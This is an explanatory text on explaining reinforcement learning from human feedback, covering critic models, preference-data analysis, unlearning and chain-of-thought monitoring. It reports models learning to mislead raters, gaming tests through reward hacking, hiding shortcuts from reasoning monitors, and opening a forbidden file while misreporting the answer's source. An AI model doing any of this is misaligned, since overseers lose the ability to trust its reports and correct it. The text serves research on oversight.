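The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. The system's design must also let the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it. The Act's transparency and oversight rules don't require a separate explanation for every recommendation. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date would probably apply to dosing software sold as a medical device.

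## Language models trained on human preferences

The language model is the agent, the prompt is its state and the answer is its action. Developers have no record of whether a chatbot's answer was helpful, unlike hospitals, which record whether a patient survived. They therefore rely on a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers.

People take part in all four phases, but their roles and powers differ. Developers choose the data and can change the reward model. Raters, who supply the comparisons during training, usually only pick the better of two answers. Evaluators judge whether the finished model is ready for release, and users can accept an answer, ignore it or ask again. Unlike a Pong agent, a language model can also write its own explanations. These take almost no effort to produce, but people can't judge whether an explanation is true by how well it is written.

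### Critiques for raters

A rater who compares two long programs may overlook a bug in the one that looks better, and the reward model then learns to favour code with that bug. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained separate language models at OpenAI to write critiques that point out problems in code. These critiques explain what is wrong with the code, not why the agent wrote it. They are easier to check than most explanations of agents because the rater can look at the line in question.

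Model-written critiques were preferred to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on code containing errors that language models had made in ordinary use. These comparisons measured only preference, but the critic models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though the models had trained on code and most of those tasks didn't involve it.

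The critics also described bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct program. When contractors worked with a critic, the team caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. So the critic did most of the detection, and the contractors mainly filtered out false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues trained the critics on human preferences too. If raters like critiques that sound thorough, a critic can earn a higher reward by listing more problems, whether or not they are real.

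### Answers that convince people without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on question answering and programming with an imperfect reward, as developers normally have to. The models learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when the answers were wrong. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but persuasive wrong answers earned a higher reward than unpersuasive ones.

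To find out whether the reward had caused the problem, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect one. The model earned a reward only for a correct answer in question answering, and only for a program that passed every test in programming. Correctness rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure", because the training had not rewarded the model for explaining its answers.

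Explanations made wrong answers look right with the imperfect reward and left people doubtful about right answers with the perfect one. A team that measured progress by approval could easily pick the more persuasive model over the more accurate one. Users are in the same position as the evaluators, but they usually have less time and see only one answer.

Critiques might help here because they give the reader a specific claim to check. But developers have to reward the critic for finding real bugs, which is easiest when they already know what the bugs are, for example because they inserted them.

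### What the comparisons reward

A set of 100,000 comparisons is too large for developers to read, and the raters may have rewarded something nobody intended, such as response length. Several methods try to describe the content of such data in words.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses the comparisons into written principles, which developers can inspect for bias. To test the principles, a language model follows them to choose between the same answers the raters compared. Suppose the method proposes "choose the longer answer" for a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons. If the model follows this principle and agrees with the raters 640 times, the principle captures something about their choices, since a coin toss would agree about 500 times.

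A match of 64% doesn't prove that raters like length, because longer answers are often more complete. To separate the two, the developer could look at the 200 pairs where the shorter answer is more complete. If the longer answer wins only 70 of these, completeness is the better explanation. Atrey and colleagues recommended the same kind of test for claims based on saliency maps.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar aim in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which learns readable descriptions of preference data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) expresses the preference model's inferences in ordinary language and makes them editable. Retzlaff and colleagues want this kind of two-way explanation from the training phase onward. A developer who finds "longer is better" among the inferences could delete it, much as Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle from their Pong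 agent's inputs.

A summary of the preference data shows what raters chose, but the reward model may have learned something else from those choices, as did the model that rewarded sunshine instead of considerate driving. A developer who wants to know why the finished chatbot rambles therefore needs an explanation of the reward model.

### Tracing one answer to the comparisons behind it

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start from a single bad answer and look for the training comparisons that led to it. Their method treats the answer as a weighted mix of comparisons:

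1. The program takes the list of numbers that the reward model computes for the answer just before the final score. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers.
2. For every training comparison, it subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's list. Fitting the reward model pushes the score of each such difference up, so anything that resembles these differences should also score highly.
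3. It finds the point closest to the bad answer that some mix of the differences can reach. The shares in the mix can't be negative and have to add up to 1.
4. It ranks the comparisons by their distance from that point and adds them to a set, nearest first, until a mix of the comparisons in the set matches the point exactly.

Suppose a chatbot gives a long, overconfident reply to a simple question, and the reply's list has only two numbers, 3 for detail and 1 for certainty. (Real lists are much longer, and their numbers have no names.) The reply's score is the sum of the two numbers, 4.

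| | Detail | Certainty | Distance from the reply | Share in the mix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 3 |
| Comparison B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 25% | 6 |
| Comparison C | 5 | −1 | 2.8 | 25% | 4 |
| Mix | 3 | 1 | – | 100% | 4 |

In comparison C, for example, the preferred answer had 5 more units of detail than the rejected one and was slightly less certain. A and B alone can't produce the reply's values, so the program adds C and stops. The reply's score is then exactly the weighted average of the three comparisons' scores. A developer who reads the three comparisons might notice that raters always chose the more detailed answer.

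Liu and colleagues combine two simpler ideas, using the nearest comparisons and finding a mix of comparisons that matches the score. The nearest comparisons alone may still be far away, in which case they explain the score badly. A mix alone can match the score, but many different mixes may do so. Adding the nearest comparisons first favours a mix of close ones without searching every possible subset, which would take far too long.

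The reasoning has two weak points. The first is that the method compares one answer's list with differences between two lists. Anything all answers have in common cancels out in the differences but stays in the answer's own list, so no mix of differences can match that list. The program then explains the nearest point it can reach, and the further away that point is, the less the explanation covers the answer itself.

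Liu and colleagues also assume that the chatbot gave the answer because the reward model scored it highly. But their training, like most training of this kind, penalises the chatbot for differing too much from the model it started as. The chatbot may therefore give a bad answer that the original model would also have given, and no comparison would have caused it.

### Unlearning the comparisons

Liu and colleagues then use the explanation to repair the model. They run the reward model's training backwards on the comparisons they found, because deleting those comparisons and retraining would take a lot of computation, and comparisons that mislead the model on one prompt may help it on another. Next, they train the language model on the new rewards, but only for the prompts it had answered badly, and penalise changes to its behaviour on the rest.

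The experiments covered dialogue and summaries of online posts, using three small models and two standard training methods, PPO and ReMax. The models first answered 500 prompts reserved for this step, and a separate reward model flagged the bad answers. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to new prompts with those it gave before any preference training. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers.

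| Task and model | PPO | PPO with unlearning | ReMax | ReMax with unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The repair helped in all eight cases, by 4 to 13 percentage points. On the prompts that had gone wrong, GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's answers 73% to 81% of the time.

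Liu and colleagues go too far in taking this last result as proof of high fidelity. The repaired models had been trained further on exactly those prompts, with labels showing which answers were bad. That training could account for some of the gain, regardless of which comparisons the program had picked. A stricter test would be to unlearn the same number of randomly chosen comparisons and check whether the answers improved as much. The researchers also scored the answers with the same reward models used to flag the bad ones, which favours the repaired models, though evaluation with GPT-4 gave similar results.

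The results also don't show whether the explanation helps a person, because a program acted on it. Doctors in the simulated sepsis ward gave little credit to the past cases that had most influenced their agent. Such examples might be more useful to developers, who can relabel a misleading comparison or change the instructions to raters, than to doctors, who can't do anything about an old record.

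### The model's written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and evaluators read it, or have another model read it, to check for cheating or harmful plans. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from competing companies and several institutes, calls this monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

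A language model's written reasoning is more likely to be faithful than explanations from agents trained to imitate people's reasons. The model writes it before the answer and can use it as working memory, so on a hard enough problem the text has to contain some of the reasoning that leads to the answer. But the model may leave out the rest, including the part an evaluator cares about.

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which it could measure this. During a small training run that wasn't part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. A shortcut here means reward hacking, such as getting a program past its tests without solving the problem. Cheng (2026), in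 *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report:

| | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |

The solutions showed more shortcuts than before, but someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the signs are accurate, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The use of related words fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

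In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop writing about them. It is less clear that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, since models tend to find more of them during reinforcement learning anyway.

### Why a graded explanation loses its value as evidence

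A model penalized for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it. Suppose a proper solution earns 6 points on average because it sometimes fails, a shortcut earns 10, and the grader deducts 5 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. Giving up the shortcut then raises the model's score from 5 to an average of 6, while leaving it unmentioned raises the score to 10.

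| Behaviour | Task reward | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task properly | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Take the shortcut and mention it | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Take the shortcut silently | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Without the deduction, the model gets the same reward whether or not it discloses a shortcut, so it has no incentive to hide one. The deduction makes hiding a shortcut score 5 points more than disclosing it. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so the model can learn to hide shortcuts without intending to deceive.

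Google's figures can illustrate how this affects an evaluator's judgement. Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 20% of tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. If it hides 11.2% of its shortcuts, the probability that it took one when its reasoning mentions none is 0.2 × 0.112 / (0.2 × 0.112 + 0.8), or 2.7%. If it hides 36.4%, the probability is 8.3%, about three times as high, though the evaluator sees no shortcut mentioned in either case.

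The same mechanism affects the persuasive answers that Wen and colleagues studied. A good explanation is a sign of a correct answer only if the model is not rewarded for sounding right. Once raters' approval is the reward, training improves the explanation and the answer separately, and the explanation is often easier to improve.

Grading the reasoning doesn't always do measurable damage. OpenAI also graded some models' reasoning by accident, and concluded after investigating that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The two cases are consistent if the harm depends on how often the graded text changes the reward, but neither company's experience shows how often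 that must happen to cause harm.

### Other influences on the reasoning

Developers can also lose this evidence without grading the reasoning. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined how several stages of building a model affect two abilities.

One is how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, a monitor gets to see the steps. If it can solve the problem without them, the text may be incomplete and the answer will still be right. This ability improved with some changes to the model's architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before any preference training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

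perplexity = e^(average of −ln(probability given to the actual next piece of text))

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because doing so tends to make models better at nearly everything. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading companies to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to what their models can do without written reasoning.

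The other ability is controlling what the reasoning looks like, such as leaving something out when a user asks. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both strengthen this ability. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could in principle also do so when it detects monitoring.

Wang and colleagues rightly call both measures imperfect stand-ins. The measures capture what a model can do, and a model that could hide its reasoning may still write it out honestly. Still, based on the two results together, the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

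Tests of finished models support this expectation. An earlier OpenAI study of models' control over their reasoning described that reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. OpenAI's later system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that several properties that make models easier to monitor were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning and controlled the content of their reasoning better when asked. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes came faster than they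 had anticipated.

The trend, however, isn't uniform. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test didn't exist yet.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

If a poorly chosen reward can make reasoning less informative, a better one might make it more so. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output. They measure this as mutual information:

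information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty afterwards

Suppose a model is equally likely to comply with a harmful request or refuse it, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If someone reading the reasoning can predict the model's choice with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits. The reward needs no labels and no monitor that looks for bad behaviour, so the model isn't penalised for admitting to it.

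The researchers tested this on three models whose reasoning they had made harder to monitor by compressing it, training against a monitor, or training on specially written documents. Monitoring improved for all three. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning.

This weakens the case for a blanket rule against training on reasoning, since the effect evidently depends on what the reward favours. But reasoning can predict an output perfectly without giving the real reason for it. For example, a model could copy an answer from a file it shouldn't have opened and write "the answer is 42, as the formula shows", which predicts the output but misstates its source. To detect shortcuts of this kind, evaluators need a test that doesn't rely on the written reasoning.

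### What carries over from games and robots

Reasons attached to comparisons transfer well to this setting because language models are already good at handling text. As with the robot that had to pick the larger box, a rater could add a reason such as "because it answers the question, not because it is longer". Giving reasons still takes extra effort, and the reasons can still be wrong.

The robot arm's method of reporting what it is uncertain about should also work for language models. If a reward model is uncertain whether raters value brevity, the system could show them two equally correct answers of different lengths to compare. As with the arm, the developers would then have to treat the replies as evidence about brevity only.

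Readable policies are much harder to transfer to language models, because nobody can write a short list of meaningful inputs that covers everything a chatbot might discuss. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) suggests the more modest step of making only the reward readable. For text, the tree's questions, such as whether an answer expresses uncertainty, could come from written principles, but a language model would have to answer each one and could get it wrong.

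Techniques that compare the values of a few actions, such as SARFA and HIGHLIGHTS, suit language models least. A chatbot chooses each small piece of text from a vocabulary of many thousands, most single choices hardly matter, and the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer. Highlighting a word in the prompt also wouldn't reveal the model's goal.

The test with the invisible Pong opponent can be applied to language models almost unchanged. If a coding model's reasoning presents a solution as its own work, an evaluator can remove the file with the expected results, rerun the task and check whether the model still solves it. This works whether or not the reasoning is honest, but the evaluator has to guess which file the model may have used.
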